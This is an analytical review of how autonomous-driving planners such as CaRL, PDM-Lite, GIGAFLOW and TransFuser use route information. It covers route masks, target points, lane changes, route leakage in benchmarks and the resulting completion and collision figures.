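Jaeger and colleagues describe fixed lane changes as a major limitation of the leading rule-based planners too, including PDM-Lite. The Autopilot, which has no learned parts, follows a dense line of route points and makes an emergency stop if it detects a hazard in an area ahead of the car. When the line moves into another lane, the Autopilot follows it without checking for traffic approaching from behind. Planners trained to imitate such experts can learn to do the same, and PlanT 2.0 appears to have memorised where some lane changes occur.

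PDM-Lite nevertheless has the fewest vehicle collisions of the five planners on Longest6 v2. But it gets advance information about which staged hazard is coming and has special rules for some hazards. It also averages only 12.5 km/h, compared with 16.4 km/h for CaRL, and has 4.5 times as many slow-driving faults. So a planner can follow a fixed route without crashing often, at least if it drives slowly and has this much information. Some of the slow driving may come from waiting at planned lane changes, but Jaeger and colleagues don't measure how much.

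### Planning for a lane change that may fail

A route planner doesn't have to fix the spot in advance. Jones, Haas-Heger and van den Berg (2022), in *Lane-Level Route Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a planner at the robotics company Nuro that treats each lane change as an attempt that traffic may block. If a car keeps trying over a distance ℓ, its chance of success is

f(ℓ) = 1 − exp(−αℓ)

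where α is the average number of successful lane changes per metre when a car tries constantly. Suppose that α is 0.01, or one success per 100 m. If the lane change has to happen within 20 m, the chance of success is only 18%. Over 300 m it is 95%. A route that allows only a short stretch for the lane change will therefore often ask for something that traffic makes impossible, even if there is plenty of room further on.

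The planner divides each lane into short sections and works out the best action for every section, rather than a single path, so if a lane change fails, the car continues in its lane and already has an instruction for the next section. The car should start trying to change lanes once the expected cost of the remaining trip from the neighbouring lane, plus the cost of the lane change, is lower than the expected cost from its current lane. Starting late risks a missed exit, but starting early can put a slow vehicle in a fast lane, where it holds up traffic. This particularly concerned Jones and colleagues because some of their vehicles are slow. Roach would have the same problem driving at 22 km/h on a road where others drive at 80.

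The model also allows a forced lane change, which always succeeds but carries a large extra cost. Without it, any route that might miss the last exit would have an infinite expected cost. The planner uses this option only when the alternatives are worse, whereas a fixed route can require a car to stop or force its way in at any planned lane change. Jones and colleagues tested the routes and computing time but not collisions, so the number of crashes this approach would prevent remains unknown.

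## Drawing the route only inside intersections

In CaRL's final input, Jaeger and colleagues draw the route only where it passes through an intersection. A* still computes a lane-by-lane route before the drive begins, but the route mask is blank between intersections, so the policy has to find its lane there from the road surface and the lane markings.

The change affects only the policy's input. Progress is still measured along the A* route, and the car may still stray up to 30 m from it. In the toy policy with two steering inputs, the change is equivalent to removing the distance to the route on ordinary roads. The distance to the lane centre is the only input left there, so training has to put weight on it.

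### Choosing a lane where the mask still shows one

Jaeger and colleagues report that with this input, the policy learned to choose its own lane, even inside intersections, where the mask still marks a single lane. It also had fewer collisions at planned lane changes, but it now sometimes took the wrong turn. They don't report what share of the distance the car drove outside the A* lane with either version of the mask.

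The policy stopped following the mask's lane even inside intersections, the only place the mask was still drawn, probably because the mask had become a poor guide to the lane. The training routes changed lanes at random between intersections, and the policy's input no longer showed these changes. A car that kept its lane would often reach an intersection where the mask started one lane over.

If the route went straight on, the car lost nothing by keeping its lateral position, because CaRL's reward has no lane-centre penalty inside intersections. The mask still showed the correct direction, so the policy had an incentive to take the direction from it and ignore the lane. Haro and colleagues' walking robot changed in a similar way when its training paths became unreliable. For CaRL, though, this explanation is inferred from how the routes were generated.

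### Fewer collisions, more wrong turns

Jaeger and colleagues compared the new input with an image in Roach's format that showed the full route. Both policies trained with CaRL's reward for 10 million simulated steps, so the full-route policy isn't Roach itself, and Roach's 3.5 m rule didn't apply to it. The results are averages over five training runs, each tested three times on Longest6 v2. The ± figures are standard deviations across the training runs.

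| | Roach-style image, full route | New image, route only in intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Image size and channels | 192 × 192 × 15 | 256 × 256 × 10 |
| View ahead / behind / to each side | 30 / 8 / 19 m | 78 / 50 / 64 m |
| Driving score | 41 ± 2 | 31 ± 7 |
| Route completion | 94 ± 2 | 63 ± 8 |
| Vehicle collisions | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| Route deviations | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Vehicle collisions fell by about a third, which Jaeger and colleagues attribute to the policy being able to choose where to change lanes and seeing other vehicles earlier. They attribute the 10-point fall in driving score to the 31-point fall in route completion, which they trace to inconsistent driving at intersections. The fall in driving score is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. They report no measure of spread for collisions or deviations.

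Wrong turns can't easily explain the whole 37-point loss of route completion. The 36 routes average about 1.5 km, or 54 km in total, so a policy that completes 63% of that distance drives about 34 km. If the deviation figure of 0.30 is per kilometre, the policy made about ten wrong turns, which ended 28% of the drives. Those drives would account for 28 points of the loss if they had all ended at the start line, and 14 points if they had ended halfway on average.

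So the new policy probably failed to finish many routes for other reasons, such as getting stuck or running out of time. Both might well happen if the policy had only partly learned to use its new image.

The fall in collisions also improved the driving score less than one might expect. Dividing driving score by route completion gives a rough average penalty factor, weighted towards the drives that got furthest. This factor rose from 0.44 with the old input to 0.49 with the new one. Part of this small rise may be because the drives were shorter, which left less time for infractions.

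### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the mask

Besides the route, the two inputs differ in the area they cover and in resolution. The new image covers 128 by 128 m, about eleven times the area of the old one. To limit the number of pixels, Jaeger and colleagues reduced the resolution from five pixels per metre to two, so a 3.5 m lane is seven pixels wide instead of about 17. They also added a layer to the network to handle the larger image.

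The new image also has different channels from the Roach-style image. It replaces the four past and present positions of each vehicle and pedestrian with a single box that encodes speed, and it adds details such as brake lights and speed signs.

These changes could affect the results in either direction. The wider view should prevent collisions regardless of the mask, particularly since the old image showed only 8 m behind the car. The lower resolution probably makes driving harder at first. Jaeger and colleagues say that the larger field of view reduces performance when there is little training data, because objects are smaller and there are more pixels to learn from.

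The wrong turns are easier to attribute to the mask than the collisions are. A policy that sees the complete route seems unlikely to start missing turns just because the image covers more ground, though it could, since the mask is also narrower in pixels and the policy had only 10 million steps to learn from it. The comparison doesn't show how much the free choice of lane affected the collisions.

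### Thirty times as much training

Jaeger and colleagues kept the new input despite its lower score because more training recovered much of the lost route completion. They increased the training data from 10 million to 300 million steps. They also raised the mini-batch size, the number of samples PPO averages over for each network update, from 1,024 to 16,384. The final run took a week on a server with eight GPUs.

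| Training steps | Mini-batch size | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,024 | 31 ± 7 | 63 ± 8 |
| 300 million | 16,384 | 64 ± 2 | 82 ± 1 |

The result from the larger dataset is an average of three training runs instead of five. The data grew 30-fold and the mini-batches 16-fold, so the network received only about twice as many updates, each averaged over far more driving.

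More than half of the 33-point gain in driving score came from fewer infractions. Route completion rose from 63 to 82, but if the penalty factor had stayed at roughly 0.49, as in the small run, the driving score would have reached only about 40. The factor instead rose to 0.78, and vehicle collisions fell from 0.91 to 0.36.

There is little evidence that the intersection-only mask is responsible for this result. Jaeger and colleagues single out the larger field of view as important for driving scores above 50 on Longest6 v2, but don't say the same of the mask. They also don't report a 300-million-step run with the full route.

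The extra training also did not recover all of the lost route completion. The final policy trained on 30 times as much driving as the small run that had the full route, but its route completion is still 12 percentage points lower. This suggests that too little training wasn't the only problem.

### Missed highway exits

According to Jaeger and colleagues, most of the final policy's infractions happen when another car runs a red light and hits CaRL, or when CaRL takes a wrong turn, most often by missing a highway exit. In their example, CaRL stays on the highway instead of taking an exit on the left.

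One plausible explanation is that the route signal now arrives too late. The image reaches 78 m ahead, so it doesn't show that the route leaves the highway until the exit is within that distance. The policy's other inputs, such as its speed and last steering command, don't indicate this either.

A car covers 78 m in 3.5 seconds at 80 km/h and in 5.6 seconds at 50 km/h. If a lane change takes three seconds, a car at 80 km/h has time for one before the exit, provided it reacts almost immediately and has a gap to move into. It would have to brake to make a second.

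Traffic makes this worse. In Jones and colleagues' model of lane changes, at a rate of one success per 100 m of trying, a car with 78 m available succeeds only 54% of the time. A policy could slow down or stop to gain time, but stopping on a highway to wait for a gap is the dangerous behaviour that the new mask was supposed to make unnecessary.

The full mask shows no more of the road ahead, but it avoids this problem because the route can move into the exit lane long before the exit comes into view. Erasing the mask between intersections removes these useful lane changes along with the pointless ones.

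If this explanation is right, more training of the same kind can reduce the number of missed exits but can't eliminate them. The policy might learn to favour the lane from which most exits leave, which is the right-hand lane on most highways, but that wouldn't have helped in the example with the exit on the left.

There are other possible explanations. An exit ramp leaves the highway at a shallow angle, so the mask for taking the exit at first looks much like the mask for driving on. A ramp at five degrees to the road is only one lane's width to the side after 40 m. CaRL may also have had little practice with exits, because its training routes took a random direction at each intersection and highway exits may have been rare.

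These explanations predict different errors. If the signal comes too late, CaRL should miss exits mainly when it is in the wrong lane as the exit enters the image. If the mask is hard to read or exits are rare in training, CaRL should also miss exits from the correct lane. Jaeger and colleagues don't report the car's lane at that moment, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

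If the problem is that the policy sees the route too late, a longer view ahead would help, but it would make the image even larger or coarser. A simpler remedy might be to give the policy a separate early notice, such as "exit left in 400 m", like the ones human drivers get from road signs. The notice contains no lane-by-lane path to follow, so the policy would still choose where to change lanes. Nobody has tested this on CaRL.

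### How planners with the full route compare

On Longest6 v2, PDM-Lite completes 100% of its routes and PlanT 96%, compared with CaRL's 82%. PDM-Lite and PlanT receive the route between intersections as well as inside them. PlanT 2.0 does too, and Gerstenecker and colleagues report that it completes 98.8%.

This pattern fits the idea that hiding the route makes planners complete fewer turns, but these planners also differ from CaRL in how they learn and in their other inputs. A full route doesn't guarantee that a planner finishes, either, since Jaeger and colleagues' versions of Roach and Think2Drive also had one and completed less than CaRL. The small run with CaRL's own reward and the full route, which is a closer comparison, reached 94%.

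CaRL partly makes up for its unfinished routes by incurring smaller infraction penalties. Its rough penalty factor of 0.78 is better than PDM-Lite's 0.73 and PlanT's 0.65. If CaRL finished every route with the same factor, it would score 78 instead of 64 and overtake PDM-Lite. This estimate is optimistic because longer drives bring more chances for infractions.

An independent test found much the same trade-off. Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, ran eight planners on four sets of CARLA routes under the newer Leaderboard 2.1 rules. CaRL had the best average penalty factor, 0.87, compared with 0.76 for PDM-Lite, but it completed only 84.7% of its routes, while PDM-Lite completed 96.4%. The two effects nearly cancelled out, giving CaRL a driving score of 74.4 and PDM-Lite 72.0.

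CaRL did best relative to the other planners on ten long routes in Town 5, which has multi-lane roads, highways and exits. It scored 73.5, and no other planner scored above 56.1. Its route completion was 83.1%, close to PDM-Lite's 86.7%. A free choice of lane should help most on such roads, so the result is encouraging for the new mask, but the wide view or the large amount of training data could equally explain it.

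Atasever and colleagues also scored individual traffic scenarios. CaRL completed 18.0% of the distance in a left turn at traffic lights and 16.3% in another scenario built around a turn, both with a perfect penalty factor. PDM-Lite completed both scenarios in full. Atasever and colleagues don't give the cause of CaRL's low completion. A wrong turn would produce this pattern, because it ends the drive without adding a penalty, but so could a car that stops and never moves again. CaRL did complete a left turn and a right turn at intersections without traffic lights, so it wasn't failing at turns in general.

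### Most later planners keep the full route

Researchers don't seem to have adopted the intersection-only mask since CaRL. In *PlanRL*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead made their policy depend more on the route. Their planner builds on Roach and draws the complete A* route as a line, which they found works better than Roach's filled strip. The policy picks an acceleration and a sideways offset from the route of up to 3.5 m, and a separate program turns these into a smooth path.

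This design defines the car's movement relative to the route. An offset of 3.5 m is enough to reach the next lane, so in principle the policy could delay a planned lane change. But Lim and colleagues kept Roach's reward and its 3.5 m rule, both of which discourage such a delay. On 76 routes from an older CARLA benchmark, their planner completed 99% and scored 80, while Roach completed 96% and scored 75. They don't report collisions during lane changes separately, so it isn't clear whether the policy ever used its offset to delay one.

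Lim and colleagues also tested the published version of CaRL, which completed 73% of the same routes. In two further tests in dense traffic, it completed 84% in Town 1 and 53% in Town 2. These figures are weak additional evidence of wrong turns. Lim and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair because CaRL had trained with a different car and a different version of CARLA.

Many of CaRL's drives in these tests ended because the car got stuck. This happened 1.44 times per kilometre on the 76 routes and 5.89 times per kilometre in Town 2. A wrong turn would also have ended the drive, because CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* has the same 30 m rule. However, Lim and colleagues don't list route deviations.

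The planners in *Bench2Drive-Plan* also work from a lane-level route. In training, this route is the sequence of lanes the recorded car drove through, and in testing, it comes from a graph search. The training route therefore reveals the expert's choice of lanes, which makes an imitation policy even more likely to rely on it than on a route computed in advance.

The method closest to CaRL's mask appears in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which describes a miniature car that steers from a camera image and one of three commands: follow the lane, turn left or turn right. In the training data, a turn command is active only while the car is inside an intersection. Everywhere else the command is to follow the lane, even when a turn is coming up, so the policy has to find the lane in the camera image.

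Getting route information late matters much less for this car than for CaRL, because its speed was limited to 0.15 m/s in the physical tests and none of its commands involves a lane change. The design shows that a policy can use a route signal present only at intersections, but it provides no evidence about highway exits.

### The missing experiment

To separate the effect of the mask from that of the wider view, researchers would need to vary one while keeping the other fixed. Jaeger and colleagues report results for only three of the eight possible combinations of image, mask and amount of training:

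| Image | Route mask | 10 million steps | 300 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach-style | Full route | DS 41, RC 94 | Not reported |
| Roach-style | Only in intersections | Not reported | Not reported |
| New, wide view | Full route | Not reported | Not reported |
| New, wide view | Only in intersections | DS 31, RC 63 | DS 64, RC 82 |

Training a policy for 300 million steps with the wide view and the full route would be the most useful additional experiment. If that policy completed about 95% of its routes and had no more vehicle collisions than CaRL's 0.36, the wide view and the extra training would explain the safer driving, and hiding the route would only have made CaRL miss some turns. If the policy instead kept crashing where the route changes lanes, despite seeing 50 m behind it, that would be good evidence that the route mask itself was the problem.

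The total number of collisions might not distinguish these cases, so the researchers would also need to count the collisions during planned lane changes. A small version of the experiment, with five runs using the wide view and the full route, would take only about four days on one GPU, since a run of 10 million steps takes roughly 19 hours. These runs would show how much of the 31-point loss in route completion came from the mask, but not whether the collisions at lane changes would persist after 30 times as much training.

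## Route signals that do not name a lane

A policy can also receive a whole route that is too coarse to show which lane to take. The nuPlan simulator gives routes as sequences of roadblocks, each covering all the parallel lanes in one direction. When Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on nuPlan, they drew these roadblocks as filled polygons in place of the A* route mask.

On a road with two lanes in each direction, the middle of the polygon lies on the marking between the lanes. A policy that steered for the middle, as it could with the A* mask, would straddle the marking and earn no reward for its progress. The policy has to use something else in the image to find a lane. The nuPlan image makes this fairly easy because it shows speed limits and traffic lights as lines along the lane centres.

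The polygons also continue between intersections, where CaRL's final CARLA input shows no route. But they don't give earlier notice of an exit, because the image still ends 78 m ahead of the car and a roadblock doesn't show which lane leads to an exit beyond that distance. If late notice is why CaRL misses highway exits in CARLA, roadblocks alone probably wouldn't fix the problem.

### CaRL's scores on nuPlan

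Jaeger and colleagues trained this version of CaRL for 500 million steps on about 269,000 recorded scenes. They tested it on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic, in which the other cars keep their distance.

The table compares CaRL with PDM-Closed, which is rule-based; PLUTO, which combines imitation with rules; and Diffusion Planner, which learns purely by imitation. The last row shows the result of replaying the human driver's trajectory.

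| Planner | Score, replayed traffic | Score, reactive traffic | Route completion, replayed | Route completion, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 90.3 |
| PLUTO | 92.6 | 89.7 | 93.0 | 86.1 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 91.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.6 | 82.7 | 94.2 | 85.9 |
| Recorded human drive | 93.5 | 80.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

In nuPlan, CaRL comes within 1.5 points of PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. It gets further along its routes than PDM-Closed and loses points mainly for collisions and comfort. In CARLA, by contrast, the rule-based PDM-Lite got further than CaRL. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to attribute this change to nuPlan's roadblocks, even though the roadblocks show the whole route.

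Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version of CaRL on twice as much data and changed its reward to match nuPlan's scoring formula. It received the same kind of route as the first version and scored 93.9 in replayed traffic and 93.1 in reactive traffic, ahead of PDM-Closed in both. The new data and reward changed the score by more than the gap between CaRL and PDM-Closed, so small differences between planners on Val14 are poor evidence about their route inputs.

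### How much nuPlan tests the choice of lane

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested their own planner on nuPlan in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, and put the distance driven in a 15-second nuPlan scene at under 100 m. On nuPlan, CaRL's image therefore shows most of the trip at the start, unlike on the much longer routes of Longest6 v2.

The starting position also often indicates a suitable lane, which the roadblocks do not specify. Each scene begins with the car where the human driver was, and a driver about to turn is usually in a suitable lane already. A policy that kept its lane would probably make few wrong turns in the next 15 seconds. On a long CARLA route, however, the policy's earlier actions determine which lane it is in when it reaches an exit.

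CaRL's nuPlan training also penalizes wrong turns less than its CARLA training. Jaeger and colleagues switched off the rule that ends a drive when the car leaves the route, because they found it hard to choose a distance limit for such short scenes. Leaving the roadblocks still reduces the progress reward to zero, but 60 of the 100 points come from a survival bonus, which the car collects as long as it doesn't crash or leave the road. The car therefore loses about 20 points for a wrong turn halfway along the route, compared with 50 in CARLA.

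PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, does well on nuPlan without much freedom to choose its lane. It searches the map for a lane-level path along the route, then simulates several speeds and sideways offsets from that path and picks the best combination. The search turns the coarse route into something like CARLA's A* route. Even with this limited freedom, PDM-Closed slightly outscores the first version of CaRL.

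CaRL's results show that reinforcement learning can produce a good planner from a route that does not specify a lane. Jaeger and colleagues did not train a nuPlan policy on a lane-level route for comparison, so it is unknown whether leaving out the lane makes lane changes safer. They also do not separately report collisions during lane changes on nuPlan.

### When the route comes from the recorded drive

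A route signal can also contain information that a navigation system would not have. Waymax, a simulator similar to nuPlan, uses recordings from Waymo's cars, but the recordings come without public route data. Jaeger and colleagues write that several projects used the human driver's recorded trajectory instead. This causes leakage, meaning that the input contains part of the answer. If the driver moved left to pass a parked van, for example, a policy that receives the driver's path does not have to work out that maneuver itself.

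According to the CaRL paper, GIGAFLOW received the lane that the human drove in, and V-Max received "a fine-grained human path", which the paper says trivialises the steering part of the task. The paper gives this as one of its reasons for not testing CaRL on Waymax.

In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) reject the recorded trajectory as a route for much the same reason as Jaeger and colleagues. For example, a trajectory that stops just before a traffic light reveals that the light was red, and one that stops in the middle of an intersection shows the policy when to yield.

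They instead build paths from the map. Each path starts in the lane nearest the car and follows the lanes that lead out of it, splitting wherever more than one lane does. The program keeps ten paths that end near the human's final position. The policy receives the path that contains the human's trajectory, as ten points spaced 5 m apart.

V-Max uses the recording to select a path, but the path follows the lanes on the map. It therefore leaves out the human's swerves and stops, but still shows which lane the human took wherever lanes split. A policy can steer by points spaced 5 m apart nearly as easily as by a route mask, so Jaeger and colleagues' complaint about steering is still partly valid, even though their description of the input doesn't match V-Max's own.

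The reward in V-Max's main experiments also favours this path. The policy gains 0.2 for each step in which it makes progress and loses 0.6 for each step more than 3.5 m from the path. If it drives a full lane away from the path, it loses more than it gains, much as Roach did.

An experiment in V-Max suggests how much the path contributes. Charraut and colleagues trained policies with the same path but different map information. With all the map points, the policy finished 96.9% of scenes without colliding, leaving the road or running a red light. With only the road edges, and no lane markings or lane centres, it finished 97.3%. The second policy did no worse without the lane information, though it could also see the road edges somewhat further away.

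The best policy in the benchmark, which used the road-edge input, also scored 93.0 for not straddling lanes, compared with 91.3 for the human drivers. It must have kept to its lane without seeing the markings, and the obvious explanation is that it used the path. However, the recorded cars mostly start in the middle of a lane, so on a straight road a policy could also do well for eight seconds by not steering.

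Releasing Waymo's own route data might not remove the leak. According to Charraut and colleagues, Waymax defines its official routes as the human driver's recorded future trajectory plus all possible routes beyond it.

### GIGAFLOW's goals

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a planner by self-play in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One policy controlled every simulated car and learned from all of them over 1.6 billion kilometres of driving. The policy never trained on human data, so any leak affects only its tests.

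For Waymax, the policy received three goals to drive to. The first was the final position of the human's recorded trajectory. The other two lay 50 m and 100 m further on, moved to the nearest lane centre. The stated reason for using these goals was that Waymax's route information had not been released.

The first goal reveals more about the lane when the car has to get closer to it. In training, the required distance varied at random between 2 and 12 m, and the policy received the current value as an input. The car has to be in the correct lane to come within 2 m of the goal, but it can come within 12 m from three lanes away. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the policy changed lanes to get closer to a goal when the required distance was small enough. They used 10 m in a separate self-play test but list no value for Waymax.

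The policy collided in 0.43% of the Waymax scenes and left the road in another 0.43%. On average, it was 5.87 m from where the human had been at the same moment, while an imitation policy tested earlier on Waymax was 2.26 m away. This is some evidence that the policy wasn't copying the human's path, although much of the distance may come from driving faster than the human along the same lane. The policy also scored 93.8 on nuPlan in reactive traffic, so its good driving doesn't seem to depend on a leak specific to Waymax.

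In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies that fell short of GIGAFLOW on both CARLA and Waymax. The causes they single out involve traffic lights and stop signs.

In GIGAFLOW's normal route input, the policy sees points about 40 m apart along all the nearby lanes, up to 200 m away, each marked with the remaining driving distance to the next goal. A lane that leads to an exit should therefore have smaller distances than one that runs past it. The input shows how the lanes compare without specifying one, rather like Jones and colleagues' planner. It also reaches more than twice as far ahead as CaRL's image, which should help with exits.

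On the original Longest6 benchmark, where traffic is slower than in v2, this planner completed 99% of its routes and had a driving score of 92. Its route deviation was 0.03, so it still occasionally took a wrong turn. These results are encouraging for a route signal that covers every lane. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't explain how they converted CARLA's route into goals, and those goals may have indicated a lane. They also trained on about a trillion samples, roughly 3,000 times as many as CaRL used in CARLA.

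### Predicting the route from the scene

A real car has no simulator to draw its route mask. In *Privileged to Predicted*, Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023) tried to replace the true mask in Roach's input with one that a network predicts from the surroundings.

They first replaced the road and lane-marking channels with predictions from three cameras. Roach kept driving even when these predictions were very poor, so they suspected that it ignored both channels and relied on the route mask. They then trained new policies with different inputs, using Roach's reward and training rules. The scores here run from 0 to 1.

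| Input | Driving score | Route completion | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach's full input | 0.778 ± 0.192 | 0.927 | 0.785 |
| No road or lane-marking channels | 0.868 ± 0.119 | 1.109 | 0.768 |
| Next target point instead of the route mask | 0.018 ± 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.858 |
| Predicted route mask | 0.484 | 0.574 | 0.883 |

Removing the road and the markings from the input did not make the policy drive worse. Özsüer and colleagues report that it learned faster and drove better, but they did three runs per input, and the results varied so much between runs that the higher score could be chance. They also report route completion above 1, which can't occur on a fixed benchmark route, so their numbers aren't comparable with scores on Longest6.

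This is good evidence that a policy with a route mask does not need lane markings, at least under Roach's rules. It is weaker evidence that the original Roach ignored them, because a policy trained without an input may learn behavior that it would not have learned with that input.

The policy with only a target point barely moved along its route, although it could see the true road and markings. The cause may have been Roach's rules, which penalize any departure from the A* route, because this policy couldn't see that route. The result therefore doesn't show that policies can't learn to use the markings. CaRL learned to drive between intersections without a mask, under rules that allowed it to choose a lane.

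Özsüer and colleagues predicted the mask with a network that takes the true road and lane-marking channels and the next five target points. It encodes the channels and the points separately, uses the points to pick out the relevant parts of the road, and then labels each pixel as on or off the route. The policy using the predicted mask reached 62% of the full-input score after 20 million training steps, twice the usual number. They trained it only once because of the cost. Since the network still received the true road and markings, a car relying on cameras alone would probably have done worse.

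Predicting the route mask removes the need for the simulator's route, but a policy can still steer by the predicted mask just as it would by the true one. This is because the network learns to reproduce CARLA's lane-level route, including its lane changes.

Errors in the prediction then cause driving errors, as happened at a left turn in the 2026 study of cross-view transformers. A policy might learn to rely less on a mask that is often wrong, as Haro and colleagues' walking robot did with its suggested paths. Özsüer and colleagues didn't test whether their policy had learned this.

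## Imitation policies that steer straight at the next target point

A target point marks only one spot in a lane, so it shows much less of the route than a mask does, but imitation policies still learn to steer by it. Jaeger and colleagues gave the first full account of this in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* in 2023, two years before Jaeger's team reported similar behavior in CaRL. They began by asking why the best imitation policies in CARLA completed most of their routes when imitation learning theory suggested they would drift off the road.

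### Why the policies should have drifted

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyze how mistakes compound in imitation learning in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert met. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about Tε mistakes in T steps. But one mistake makes the next more likely, and in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows as T²ε. With one mistake per 10,000 situations and a drive of 1,000 steps, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 100.

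Small steering errors can quickly take a car out of its lane. A 2 m wide car centered in a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m to spare on each side. If its heading is off by one degree, it reaches the edge of the lane after 43 m. A 1.5 km CARLA route is 35 times that distance.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the policy drive, ask the expert what it would have done in each situation, and add the answers to the training data. A common alternative is to train on images from a shifted camera, which show the road as it looks when the car is out of position. The leading CARLA policies of 2023 trained on fixed recordings of an expert, without either method. Yet TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar data, completed 93% of the distance on the original Longest6 benchmark. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) introduced that benchmark as a hard test, with long routes and dense traffic.

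All these policies received the next target point as an input, and Jaeger and colleagues suspected that it was correcting their steering.

### Commands against target points

Target points were still fairly new. In *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) instead trained an imitation policy with four commands: follow the lane, or go left, right or straight at the next intersection. Human drivers supplied the commands while recording the data, much as they would use turn signals.

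*Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Prakash, Chitta and Geiger, 2021) used target points, which are locations on the route, instead of commands. On ten long routes in Town 5, its camera-based policy AIM completed 61% of the distance with target points, while CILRS, an older policy that receives commands, completed 7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of target points, because AIM also plans a path, whereas CILRS predicts the steering and pedals directly.

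Prakash and colleagues fed the target point into the last stage of the network, which produces the path. They suggested that this made following the route easier to learn and could leave the earlier layers free to handle other things, such as traffic lights. In hindsight, it also made it easy for the network to learn the shortcut of steering straight at the target point.

Jaeger and colleagues trained two variants of their own version of TransFuser in six CARLA towns, changing only the route input. One variant received target points and the other received commands. They tested both in Towns 2 and 5, which they had withheld from training, on four routes, each in four kinds of weather. To reduce the influence of chance, they trained each variant with three random seeds and tested every trained policy three times.

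They also trained a command version with images from a second camera on the recording car. They shifted this camera at random by up to 1 m to either side and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. When the camera is 1 m too far to the right, the expert's path lies 1 m to its left, so a policy that copies the path learns to steer back.

| Route input | Shifted images | Driving score | Route completion | Deviations per km |
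|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation command | No | 32 ± 8 | 56 ± 12 | 0.86 |
| Navigation command | Yes | 35 ± 3 | 54 ± 4 | 0.99 |
| Target point | No | 39 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 0.00 |

The policy's route completion was 28 percentage points higher with target points than with commands alone, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. With target points it never strayed more than 30 m from the route, while with commands alone it strayed that far about once every 1.2 km. Its driving score was also 7 points higher with target points, but that difference is only about one standard error and could be due to chance.

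Jaeger and colleagues repeated the comparison with AIM, which uses neither lidar nor transformers. Route completion was 50 with commands and 86 with target points, and deviations fell from 0.96 per kilometre to zero. The driving score barely changed, at 27 with commands and 26 with target points, because AIM incurred enough extra penalties with target points to cancel out the gain in route completion.

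LAV, the policy introduced in *Learning from All Vehicles* (Chen and Krähenbühl, 2022), shows a similar jump. It plans a path from a command and then refines the path in several rounds. LAV completed 36% of its routes without refinement, 86% with one round and 92% with five. Jaeger and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in steering to the target point, which only the refinement stage receives. The completion rates support this explanation, since the first round, which introduces the target point, adds 50 percentage points and the next four together add only six.

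These results are good evidence that target points keep a policy on its route, but not that they do so by correcting its steering, because a target point also shows where to turn. Many of the command version's deviations may have been wrong turns. If steering drift had caused most of them, the shifted images should have reduced them, and they didn't. The drift may have exceeded the 1 m that the images covered, but the method does improve steering. When Jaeger and colleagues later gave such images to a target-point policy, it hit far fewer objects beside the road.

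### Forcing the car out of its lane

In a more direct test, which involved no turns, Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane and looked at the path each policy planned next. The training recordings contained nothing like this. When given target points, both TransFuser and LAV planned paths that bent towards the nearest one.

In another case, the car was forced onto the sidewalk. TransFuser with target points drove back to its lane, and so did TCP, a camera-only policy that also receives target points. TransFuser with commands got stuck on the sidewalk.

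Jaeger and colleagues present these tests as a few illustrated examples and don't report how often each policy recovered. Even so, the examples are better evidence of steering correction than the route completion figures. The three policies use different sensors and networks, but all of them receive a target point and are trained on an expert's recordings, so the behavior probably comes from these shared features.

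Jaeger and colleagues trained a version of their policy that read the target point using attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each piece of input. On average, the target point received 25% of the weight, 16.5 times an equal share. A large weight suggests that an input matters but doesn't show how the policy uses it.

They also found that when their final policy steered by more than one degree, it steered to the same side as the target point 92% of the time. The expert did so 93% of the time, so the policy could have reached 92% by driving correctly.

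### What the recordings teach

The expert's path always goes through the target points, because the expert follows the A* route and the points lie on it. Jaeger and colleagues give this as the reason that policies learn to steer toward the points.

The expert is a program that steers toward a point on the A* route at least 3.5 m ahead. A policy that steers at the target point applies nearly the same rule, but to a point that may be up to 50 m away.

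The recordings also contain almost no driving away from the route. Jaeger and colleagues discarded every drive on which the expert scored less than 100. When the car leaves its lane, the camera and lidar show the policy an unfamiliar scene, but the target point is still a pair of coordinates like those in training. The policy has learned that the path leads to those coordinates, so it plans a path to them.

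Steering straight at the next target point works well when the point is near. The point is in the centre of the lane, so driving to it brings the car back to the centre, where the scene again resembles the training data. A car with a one-degree heading error drifts about half a metre in 30 m. If it corrects its position at each target point, it stays within its 0.75 m margin, and the errors don't build up over the route.

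On short routes, a policy that only steers at the target point can score close to end-to-end driving policies. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a program that ignores all sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers only at the target point. On ten Bench2Drive routes, it had a driving score of 48.57, compared with 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD, two widely cited end-to-end policies. It successfully completed 20% of the routes, compared with 30% for each of the others.

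### A bend with a distant target point

The distance to the target point shrinks as the car approaches it, then jumps when the route input switches to the next point. Just after a jump, the new point may be past a bend, so a straight line to it cuts the corner.

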